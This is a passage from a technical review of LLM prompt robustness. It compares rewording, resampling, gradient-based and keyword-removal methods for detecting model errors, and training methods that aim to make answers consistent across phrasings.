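Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested the same questions with different wordings, formats and option orders. They used four model families and measured consistency as the share of a question's variants that received the most common answer. Three of their six question sets were objective, with one correct answer per question, and three asked for opinions or values.

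| Change | Objective questions | Questions about opinions or values |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different answer labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

On opinion questions, a flip can't reveal an error because there is no correct answer, but it does show that a single reply is poor evidence of a model's views. On objective questions, option order seems to cause far more flips than paraphrasing, but the value of 0.485 is weak evidence for this because Kamal and colleagues don't clearly say whether they matched the letters to the options' contents after shuffling. They describe doing so when they replaced the letters with other symbols. If they compared only the letters after shuffling, a model that always chose the correct option would look unstable, like the model that always chose mercury in the earlier example.

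Kamal and colleagues also don't report whether the answers that changed were wrong. None of the studies discussed here compares how well flips from rewording, reordering and format changes predict errors on the same questions. The AUROC of about 0.67 for reordering in Laya is at the low end of the 0.67 to 0.80 calculated earlier for a single rewording of mathematics problems. But the models and questions were different, and a model can give many different wrong answers to a mathematics problem but only a few to a multiple-choice question.

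A tester can still use the known mechanisms to estimate how informative each kind of flip is. Random shuffling spreads the correct answers over all positions, so it usually leaves total accuracy about the same, as most rewordings do. A flip after shuffling should be about as informative as a flip after rewording if the model has little positional bias, and less informative if the bias is strong. The skew in which positions the model picks can help a tester tell which case applies, without an answer key. A flip after a format change is the least reliable of the three, because the grading program may have misread the reply or the new layout may have made the model much less accurate. Before treating such a flip as a sign of error, a tester should read the replies and check that the model chose a different option, not just a different letter.

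## Does rewording find errors that repeated sampling misses?

Rewording finds some errors that resampling misses. When both methods use the same number of answers, rewording usually scores three to eight AUROC points higher than resampling. Some errors go undetected by both methods.

Resampling shows how the model divides its probability among answers under one wording, while rewording changes those probabilities. In the earlier medical model example, a user who resampled "Is there pleural effusion?" at temperature 1 would get a "no" only about once in 6,300 yes-or-no answers, whereas asking "Is pleural fluid present?" reveals the conflict immediately. A user who started with the second question could have found the conflict by resampling alone, because that question gets a "yes" 35 percent of the time.

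Resampling can detect when a model's answer has only a small margin over the alternatives under the user's own wording. Rewording can also detect when that margin is large under the user's wording but not under others.

### Scoring repeated samples

The standard score for resampling is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the same entropy over groups of equivalent answers that Taparia and colleagues computed across rewordings, but applied to repeated samples of one prompt. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the score is

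$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

If ten answers split seven to three, the score is 0.61. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Models Hesitate* that exact matching produces the same groups when the answers are letters or numbers. They tested four models on 130 prompts, drawing five samples per prompt. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.51 to 0.77, because it made so few errors.

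These figures overstate how well resampling works. Thirty of the prompts asked the model to follow a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits, and a program recorded only whether each reply obeyed it. The recorded "answers" were therefore already grades. The AUROC was 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.68 on math problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

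In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that resampling is least likely to find. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Errors whose samples differed in meaning became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

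They then tested several error-detection methods on four models and both question sets. The table gives each method's lowest and highest AUROC.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
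| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows largely from how Tan and colleagues sorted the errors. If all samples of a wrong answer agree, its entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. The wrong answer ties with every right answer that is equally consistent and ranks as less suspect than all the others. With half credit for ties, this gives

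$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{s}{2}$$

where $s$ is the share of right answers with zero entropy. If 80 percent of right answers are fully consistent, the AUROC is 0.40. The same sorting almost guarantees a good result on the other errors, whose samples disagree by definition and so outrank all the fully consistent right answers. The measured values don't follow the formula exactly, perhaps because the entropy came from ten samples instead of 15.

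Models make both kinds of error. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so we can estimate semantic entropy's overall AUROC by weighting its typical values, 0.45 for self-consistent errors and 0.90 for the rest. It is about 0.75 if a third of a model's errors are self-consistent, and about 0.68 if half are.

The probe results are more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't force a probe to fail. A probe is a small neural network trained on graded answers to predict from the model's hidden state whether an answer is wrong. Probes do worse on self-consistent errors, which means that these errors resemble right answers inside the model as well as in its replies. The resemblance is only partial, since even the weakest probe performed well above chance. In seven of eight cases, the drop in performance was larger when the probe was trained on questions from the other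 set, so some of what a probe learns about these errors seems to apply only to one subject.

### Checking with a second model

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger, though, and its broader knowledge may explain part of the low overlap. Models with similar ability and training data might share more errors.

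Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve their probes. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe makes a prediction from the second model's hidden state. If $s_M$ and $s_V$ are the scores from the first and second model, the combined score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

where the researchers choose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation data. With probes trained on the same question set, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

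Much of the benefit may come from using a second model that knows more. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.825 to 0.869. However, the best weight for the 72B model was 1, so the combined score ignored the 7B model's hidden state. Adding Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than the model it was checking, raised the AUROC to 0.845. This suggests that a second model also helps by representing the question differently. The method needs only one pass through the second model and no further replies, but it requires access to hidden states and graded answers for training.

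### Is 3691 a prime number?

Tan and colleagues didn't test whether self-consistent errors change under rewording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had already compared resampling with rewording in *SAC3*, and they illustrate the difference with the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" The number is prime, but the model's first answer was that it isn't and that it is divisible by 7 and 13. The resampled answers were also that 3691 is not prime. One of them gave the divisors as 7 and 19 instead, but a score that compares only the conclusions would count all the answers as agreeing.

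For the rewording test, a model first writes several questions with the same meaning as the original. A further prompt checks whether each one is equivalent, and the method discards those that fail the check. The model under test then answers the remaining questions. In the example, these were "Is the number 3691 prime?", "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" The model answered yes to all three.

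Finally, a model compares each new question and answer, taken together, with the original pair. It has to consider the question as well because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. Let $d_j$ be 1 if the pair for rewording $j$ conflicts with the original pair and 0 if it agrees. With one answer to each of $k$ rewordings, the score is

$$Z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_j$$

The score is 1 in the example, because all three answers conflict with the original one. Resampling gives a score of zero.

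On 500 questions about prime numbers, rewording raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994. On 500 questions about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, it raised the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.997. However, every number in the prime set was prime, and the correct answer to every senator question was no. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the wrong answers themselves instead of collecting the model's own errors. A model that said yes to every reworded prime question would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even if it knew nothing about primes.

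Their results suggest that such a bias could matter. When the prime set contained only wrong answers, resampling detected 48 percent of them and rewording detected 93 percent. GPT-3.5 therefore often said no to the original wording and usually said yes to the new ones. A set with as many composite numbers as primes would show whether the new wordings improved its judgement or merely changed its preferred answer. On the senator set, rewording detected 97 percent of the wrong answers with GPT-3.5, but 62 percent with GPT-4 and 66 percent with Google's PaLM 2.

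The better evidence comes from two sets of ordinary factual questions. GPT-3.5 answered them, and people checked the answers. In their comparison of models, Zhang and colleagues label the values below as accuracy, but the GPT-3.5 values match the AUROCs they report elsewhere.

| Model | HotpotQA: resampling → rewording | Natural Questions: resampling → rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.742 → 0.813 | 0.705 → 0.772 |
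| GPT-4 | 0.797 → 0.872 | 0.763 → 0.829 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.758 → 0.828 | 0.679 → 0.727 |

Rewording alone therefore added about five to eight points. The full SAC3 method also asks a second model the questions. For GPT-3.5, adding Guanaco 33B raised the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.813 to 0.870, but on Natural Questions it stayed at 0.772. The full method's results thus overstate the benefit of rewording alone.

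Both methods used ten additional answers, but rewording took more model calls. If every step takes one call, resampling needs 20 calls, ten for answers and ten for comparisons. Rewording needs 31, because it also takes one call to write the new questions and ten to check them. Resampling could use the extra 11 calls to draw and compare five more answers, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this. They did find that adding rewordings helped less after about five, so a user could make fewer calls. Cox and colleagues also kept the number of answers constant, and found gains of three to six points with GPT-3.5.

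### Adding noise to the question

A method can detect that an answer is fragile even if the answer doesn't change. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, studied what they call stubborn errors, which a model gives confidently and consistently. They suggest that many parts of a network support a well-learned fact, so small changes to the network's weights hardly affect it, while a memorised error depends on more precise weights.

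To test an answer, they calculate a gradient $g$, which describes how changes to the weights in the model's last block would affect the probability of its own answer. They then add random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the question's tokens, and calculate a second gradient $g'$ for the same answer. The suspicion score is

$$S = \|g\|\,\big(1-\cos(g,g')\big)$$

It is high when the original gradient is large and the noise changes its direction.

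Liew and colleagues drew five samples for each question and kept the questions with high agreement, whether the answers were right or wrong. On these questions, their score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 across two Llama models and three question sets, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Their score beat the best competing score by anywhere from less than one point to about 12 points. Semantic entropy did better here than on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, probably because high agreement among five samples still allows some variation.

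Another experiment used paraphrases instead of noise. Across six tests, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.76 with paraphrases and between 0.69 and 0.81 with noise. Paraphrases did better in only one test, by about a tenth of a point. But this comparison used the full question sets, not just the stubborn errors, and the paraphrases seem to have replaced only the noise inside the gradient score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that noise works better than rewording a question and comparing the answers.

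The explanation is also open to doubt because the theory concerns small disturbances, but in Llama 3 8B the standard noise was 14 times as large as the embeddings. If noise that strong makes the two gradients nearly unrelated, the score depends mainly on the size of the original gradient, which tends to grow as the model's confidence falls. The score may therefore partly measure confidence. The method's ranking also depended on how Liew and colleagues graded answers. On the full question sets, it ranked first in all 12 tests when they graded by similarity in meaning, but in only six when they graded by word overlap.

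The method can find errors even when the answer doesn't change, but it needs access to the model's gradients, which most commercial services don't provide. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may flag rare but correct facts, because a model may have memorised those in the same fragile way.

### Deleting a misleading clue

Rewording can't remove a clue that is part of the question. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must decide whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The All-Stars clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart. Any valid rewording would still have to mention the label, so the misleading association could survive.

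Tong and colleagues instead neutralise one keyword at a time and measure how much the model's preference between the two candidate answers changes. They then remove an influential keyword and repeat the test on the rest of the question. Removing a misleading keyword may shift the model from a wrong answer to the right one, while removing the decisive keyword behind a right answer should leave the model without a clear preference. They train a classifier on graded answers to distinguish these patterns.

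Removing a keyword changes the question and can change its correct answer, so it isn't rewording, and a new answer isn't a flip as defined here. The method also needs a second candidate answer, which another model has to supply when the question doesn't include one.

On GSM8K, Tong and colleagues combined keyword removal with SelfCheckGPT, which measured how often 20 resampled replies contradicted the original. The combination had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.783 for resampling alone and about 0.73 to 0.76 for keyword removal alone. The gain suggests that the two methods find partly different errors, but the combination was trained on graded answers and needed much more computation than resampling alone. Combining the methods brought no gain on ScientistQA, a set of questions about which of two scientists fits a description.

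Their analysis of errors indicates how many a change of input might correct. They gave the model the calculations from the correct GSM8K solutions, without the results or the story, and tested whether it could complete them. For 47 percent of its errors, the model could usually do the calculations, but resampling rarely helped, with at least five of six samples giving a wrong answer to the full problem. Rewording could probably correct a smaller share, because the simplified version also reveals which calculations to perform.

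### When the question is ambiguous

Answers can also vary without any error. The prompt *Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War* has two correct answers, and a model that knows both may alternate between them. If a model gives $N$ correct answers equally often, the semantic entropy is $\ln N$, or 0.69 for two.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. It uses 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It scores each measure with a ratio that is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the wrong ones first. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one correct answer and 0.429 on those with several. Adding vague questions to the single-answer set reduced semantic entropy's score there to 0.444.

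The vague questions lowered the score for a different reason. The models almost never asked for clarification. They usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently, with less uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. Resampling can therefore miss the problem, because an ambiguous question doesn't always produce varied answers. Rewording might lead the model to choose another interpretation, but these tests didn't include it.

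When a language model rewords an ambiguous question, it may write one interpretation into the new wording, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*. For example, "When did the team win the championship?" doesn't identify the team or the competition. If all the rewordings adopt the same interpretation, the answers agree and the ambiguity goes unnoticed. If they adopt different ones, the answers may change without any error, as could happen with the earlier question about Walter Matthau's first movie.

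Chen and colleagues instead used small edits that preserve any ambiguity in the question, such as expanding "who's" to "who is" or replacing a word with a synonym from a dictionary. On questions about images, they measured how well variation in the answers separated ambiguous questions from clear ones. Targeted word edits gave an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.637 for paraphrases by a language model and 0.644 for plain resampling. The methods used different numbers of model calls, and the AUROCs measure how well each method detects ambiguous questions, not wrong answers.

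Even with careful edits, a reviewer can't tell from a changed answer alone why it changed. With Gemma 3 27B, the rule-based edits flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous image questions but also 46 of 180 clear ones. Of these false alarms, 22 were on questions that asked the model to count objects, and were probably due to its difficulty with counting. A reviewer who sees an answer change should therefore check whether the question has more than one reasonable interpretation before treating the answer as an error.

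### Errors that neither method exposes

Neither method detects an error if the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample and under every wording. This can happen when the model has firmly learned something false, always misreads the question in the same way, or follows a misleading clue that every valid rewording preserves. Some of the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues found are probably like this.

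When a model has learned something false, resampling can rank its answers worse than chance. On TruthfulQA, Liew and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.42 for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, so wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. Their gradient score reached 0.67 for Llama and 0.66 for Mistral.

Tong and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. On TriviaQA, they classified 47.6 percent of the errors as wrong knowledge because the model clearly preferred the wrong answer when asked without the accompanying text. Their theory implies that changing the input should help little in finding such errors, but their full detector, which also used information other than the effects of removing keywords, had an AUROC of 0.949. A version that used only the changes in hidden states caused by removing keywords had an AUROC of 0.755, so those changes alone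 can't explain the full detector's performance.

Comparing an answer with an outside source avoids the problem that a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. On the full ScientistQA set, the fact-checking program MiniCheck reached an AUROC of 0.987 when Tong and colleagues gave it complete profiles of both scientists. But those profiles contain the facts that decide the question, so the program had something close to an answer key.

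## Does training on many phrasings make a model stable on new ones?

Training on many phrasings makes a model more stable on phrasings like those in its training data. The gain is smaller when the task is also new, and models still lose accuracy on instructions by writers whose work was not in the training data. The studies below train on verified answers instead of pseudo-labels, which separates the effect of phrasing from that of wrong labels.

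### Rewarding agreement in ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "X was born in Y". Given X, BERT, an early Google language model, has to supply Y. For Adriaan Pauw, the larger version of BERT completed "was born in" correctly with Amsterdam, but it completed "is native to" with Madagascar and "is a Y-born person" with Luxembourg. It also made errors that were stable across phrasings, such as naming Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different patterns.

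They then trained the smaller version of BERT to agree with itself. Let $Q_n$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers under pattern $n$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The consistency loss adds up this divergence in both directions over all pairs of patterns for the same fact:

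$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n<m} \big[D_{KL}(Q_n\|Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m\|Q_n)\big]$$

The loss is zero when all patterns produce the same probabilities, whether or not those probabilities favor the correct answer. Elazar and colleagues therefore combined it with BERT's ordinary fill-in-the-blank training on the same patterns. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others.

| Training | Accuracy | Pairs of patterns with the same answer | Right under every pattern |
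|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Fill-in-the-blank only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Fill-in-the-blank and consistency loss | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

The combined training improved all three measures on relations left out of that training. Almost half of the gain in agreement (2.7 of 5.8 points) also occurred without the consistency loss. Training with the consistency loss alone made the model much more consistent, but it lost most of its accuracy. The model had learned an easier way to produce matching answers than recalling facts, and most of its consistent answers were wrong.

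The gain didn't carry over to a different kind of task. Elazar and colleagues trained the more consistent model further on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, and tested it on reworded SQuAD questions. It did no better than ordinary BERT with the same further training.

### Three training methods

The simplest method mixes templates in the training data. If a data set has five templates, each question can appear once in each, with the same correct answer. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) draws a template at random from a large pool and replaces it after every few training steps. The model trains with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct tokens. This loss doesn't compare one template with another, so the model becomes consistent only as it learns to give the correct answer under each.

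A second approach adds a penalty when the outputs for two templates differ. A method called PPCL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\|m) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\|m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

Unlike the KL divergence, it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For an example with $k$ templates, the full loss is

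$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \cdot \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{l<l'} \mathrm{JS}(\bar p_l, \bar p_{l'})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\bar p_l$ is the model's output under template $l$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 under one template and 0.3 under another. The divergence is then 0.21. It falls to zero if both probabilities become 0.9, but also if both become 0.3. Only the cross-entropy term favours the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer with certainty under every template has no divergence left to penalise, so the penalty matters only for examples that the model hasn't fully learned.

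The third method works on hidden states. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, describe a method called CoIN, which takes the hidden state $h$ at the last token of a prompt with its answer. It pulls $h$ towards the state $h^+$ of the same example under another template and pushes it away from the states $h_j^-$ of other examples with different answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ctr} = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

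The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The constant $\tau$, which Yan and colleagues set to 0.05, makes the loss sensitive to small differences in cosine. If the cosine is 0.9 for the matching example and 0.8 for a single other example, the loss is 0.13. If the second cosine is 0.6 instead, the loss is 0.002. CoIN adds this loss to the cross-entropy loss.

### One comparison of all three

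*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compares the three methods on four models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. The models were trained on up to 48 data sets, with tasks such as summarising texts and classifying reviews, and tested on 11 data sets with different tasks, including common-sense reasoning and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The choice of tasks follows T0, an earlier model trained on many templates. All templates came from PromptSource, a public collection of templates written by people, and Sadrieh removed those that changed the task or that no model could answer properly.

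Sadrieh asked how much of the variation comes from templates that are good or bad for every example. Let $s_{il}$ be the score on example $i$ under template $l$, and $\bar s_l$ the average score under that template. The interaction fraction is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\max_l \bar s_l - \min_l \bar s_l}{\frac1N\sum_i \left(\max_l s_{il} - \min_l s_{il}\right)}$$

The numerator is the gap between the best and worst template overall, and the denominator is the average gap for individual examples. If one template were best and another worst on every example, $\rho$ would be 0. In the earlier table of ten questions, every wording scored 60 percent even though individual answers changed, so $\rho$ would be 1.

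On average across the four models and 11 test sets, 54 percent of the variation per example came from the combination of template and example. Picking the best overall template could not remove that portion. The fraction was over 70 percent on ANLI, a set of difficult inference questions, but only 15 percent on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly everything.

Templates can also push the same parameter in opposite directions during training. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each template, which shows the direction that template would move each parameter. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57 percent of the parameters, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. The 57 percent figure overstates the disagreement, because one template with the opposite sign is enough to create a conflict. With five templates,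 close to the average number here, random signs would produce a conflict on 94 percent of parameters. The gradients had an average cosine of 0.54, so their overall directions were mostly similar.

### More templates help, but less on new tasks

Sadrieh scored each answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the reply in the same order. The main measure of instability is the variance of each example's score across templates. It excludes examples on which the model scores below 0.375 under every template, because a model that always fails would otherwise look stable. The table gives this answer variance for the two small models after training on different numbers of templates with plain mixing.

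| Templates per data set | Llama 1B, training tasks | Llama 1B, new tasks | Qwen 0.6B, training tasks | Qwen 0.6B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.149 | 0.070 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.053 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| 5.3 on average | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| 6.3 on average | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.033 | 0.119 |

Training on all the templates instead of one cut the variance by more than half in both models when they were tested on new examples from the training tasks with the same pool of templates. On new tasks with new templates, it cut the variance by 23 percent for Llama and 11 percent for Qwen. Most of the benefit for Llama came from adding the second template, and the last addition made no difference on new tasks.

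For the first row of the table, Sadrieh trained on only the first template in each data set's list. When Sadrieh trained Llama 1B on only the third template instead, the variance on new tasks was 0.103, lower than in any row of the table. But this model was also less accurate, with an average score of 0.47, compared with 0.54 after training on all templates.

Mixing templates in random order gave the highest average score on new tasks for three of the four models. The schedule in *PAFT*, which uses one template at a time, was better only for Llama 1B.

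### The penalty works on trained templates

The table compares PPCL with a version that also places the same templates of each example together in a batch but has no divergence penalty, which isolates the penalty's effect. It shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between templates at the first token of the answer, without the penalty and then with it. Lower values mean more consistent outputs.

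| Model | Trained templates | New templates and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.026 → 0.024 | 0.081 → 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.025 → 0.021 | 0.058 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.030 → 0.036 | 0.080 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.063 → 0.056 | 0.070 → 0.069 |

In Sadrieh's comparison, the penalty made the two Llama models' outputs more consistent on trained templates than any other method did. On new templates and tasks, however, both models were slightly less consistent with the penalty than without it, so testing only on the trained templates would have made the penalty look effective.

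The test changed both the tasks and the templates, so either change could have caused the loss of the advantage. Sadrieh also chose a separate learning rate for each method. For Qwen3 0.6B, the rate with the penalty was a third of the rate without it, which may explain why the penalty didn't help even on the templates used in training.

Llama 3.1 8B is a partial exception. The penalty did not bring its output probabilities closer together on new tasks, but its answers varied less with the penalty than with any other method (a variance of 0.022, compared with 0.034 without the penalty), and its average score was among the best. In the other three models, the penalty increased the answer variance on new tasks.

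### Similar hidden states don't guarantee similar answers

CoIN also achieved its immediate aim of bringing examples with the same meaning closer together. At the last token of the answer, their cosine similarity was 0.74 to 0.79 higher than that of other examples, while most other methods produced a difference close to zero. But a user's prompt doesn't contain the answer, and at the last token of the prompt, the difference for Llama 1B was only 0.21, compared with 0.24 for plain mixing, which has no contrastive term. Since CoIN contrasts examples with different answers, a model can satisfy the contrastive term largely by representing the answer it has just read.

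Sadrieh then applied the contrastive term at the last token of the prompt in the two small models. The difference there rose to 0.61, but the answers did not become more stable. The average score barely changed for Llama 1B and fell by 4.4 points for Qwen 0.6B. Elazar and colleagues had found something similar in BERT, whose hidden states grouped by sentence pattern rather than by subject. In nearly all the models they tested, the strength of this grouping had almost no correlation with how consistent the answers were.

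These results don't necessarily contradict Liu and Chu's experiment, in which replacing one prompt's hidden state with another's brought the probabilities closer together. Liu and Chu copied the whole state, while CoIN only changes the angle between states relative to other examples. Two states can have a high cosine similarity and still lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two answers.

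### A more stable model that is wrong every time

Sadrieh also developed two methods to handle the conflict between gradients. One, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest fifth of the values in each template's gradient, chooses a direction for each parameter by a vote across templates, and averages only the gradients that point in that direction. In the two small models, it roughly halved the answer variance on new tasks, from 0.119 to 0.067 for Llama and from 0.111 to 0.056 for Qwen, with almost no change in the average score.

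Sadrieh looked at six questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect. These were the questions on which Llama 1B's answers had varied most after plain mixing. One describes a couple who got engaged and asks for the more likely effect: "They planned a wedding" or "They took some time apart". After plain mixing, the model chose the wedding, the correct answer, under three of seven templates. After Prompt-TIES, it chose time apart under all seven. A user who tried several templates would have noticed a problem with the first model but not with the second.

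Prompt-TIES did better on most of the other questions. It was right under every template on three of the six, and the total number of right answers rose from 20 to 29 out of 42. But Sadrieh had picked these questions because the other model was very unstable on them, so almost any second model would have looked more stable.

The variance measure leaves out questions that the model never gets right, so a method can lower its reported variance by turning unstable answers into stable errors. The couple's question, for example, counts towards the average after plain mixing, when the model sometimes gets it right, but not after Prompt-TIES, when it never does. The average scores suggest that creating stable errors wasn't the main effect of Prompt-TIES, but variance alone couldn't rule it out.

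The halving also depends on how Sadrieh measured variance. Among examples that got a perfect score under at least one template, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 25 percent for Llama and 35 percent for Qwen. When the models ranked the given options instead of writing an answer, the reductions were 11 and 2 percent. Much of the improvement may therefore be in the text the models write rather than in which option they rank highest.

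The advantage of Prompt-TIES over the other methods disappeared in the two larger models. Sadrieh trained these models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and suggests that this makes gradients harder to combine. Since both larger models used LoRA and neither smaller one did, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of LoRA. Qwen3 8B was an outlier in several comparisons, probably because its output layer, unlike Llama 3.1 8B's, wasn't trained.

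The thesis is good evidence that a consistency penalty can fail to transfer, but weaker evidence that it generally fails. No model had more than eight billion parameters, most answers were short, and Sadrieh tuned the penalty's strength on only one model. The significance tests resampled the test examples but not the training runs, so they don't measure how much the results would change if training were repeated.

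### Who wrote the test phrasings?

A held-out template may still resemble the training templates if the same people or models wrote both. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) used the same two language models to reword training and test questions. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, instead asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for models that others had already trained.

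| Study | Source of training phrasings | Source of test phrasings | Same source? | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | ParaRel | ParaRel | Yes | New relations |
| Sadrieh | PromptSource | PromptSource | Yes | New tasks |
| Wei and colleagues (PAFT) | Ten language models | The same ten models | Yes | Same tasks, new examples |
| Choi | Two language models | The same two models | Yes | Same subjects, new questions |
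| Yan and colleagues (CoIN) | Human-written FLAN templates | PromptBench and automatic edits | No | Same tasks, new examples |
| Sun and colleagues | Flan, P3 and Alpaca collections | Graduate students | No | Separate benchmarks |

### New phrasings from the same language models

*PAFT* reports the largest gains. Wei and colleagues had ten language models write a pool of prompts for each task, then randomly split the pool into 400 for training and 50 for testing. They trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on each of four data sets, using the same training settings throughout. Training on the 400 prompts gave an average accuracy of 87.5 percent on the test prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between prompts. Training on a single human-written prompt gave 81.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. About ten good prompts were usually enough for most of the gain.

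But the test prompts were not all new. The paper prints a sample of ten training prompts and ten test prompts for each task. For HellaSwag, a prompt for the letter of the option that "correctly predicts the outcome" appears in both lists. The lists for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, also share a prompt. The training list for a third task, Winogrande, contains "Fill in the blank with the correct answer" twice. If a pool contains duplicates, a random split will put copies of some prompts in both the training and test sets.

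The printed samples suggest that this happened often. If a task's training and test sets shared only one prompt, two random samples of this size would both include it with a probability of

$$\frac{10}{400}\times\frac{10}{50} = 0.005$$

Prompts overlapped in two tasks, but the samples may not be random, so they can't be used to estimate the true overlap. Even apart from exact duplicates, many of the prompts differ by only a few words. *PAFT* shows that a model can become stable across the kinds of prompts that ten language models typically write, but not that it would be equally stable with prompts from other sources.

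Choi had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reword multiple-choice questions, and trained three models to restate the question, check that the same option still fits, and then answer. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across a question's three wordings, averaged over questions and converted from the paper's logarithmic score.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: spread (points) | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: spread (points) |
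|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22 → 16 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26 → 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 16 → 14 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 14 → 13 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, even though it was trained on correct answers. Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent. A developer who had only unlabelled questions and measured consistency would have preferred the new Llama model and rejected the new Mistral one.

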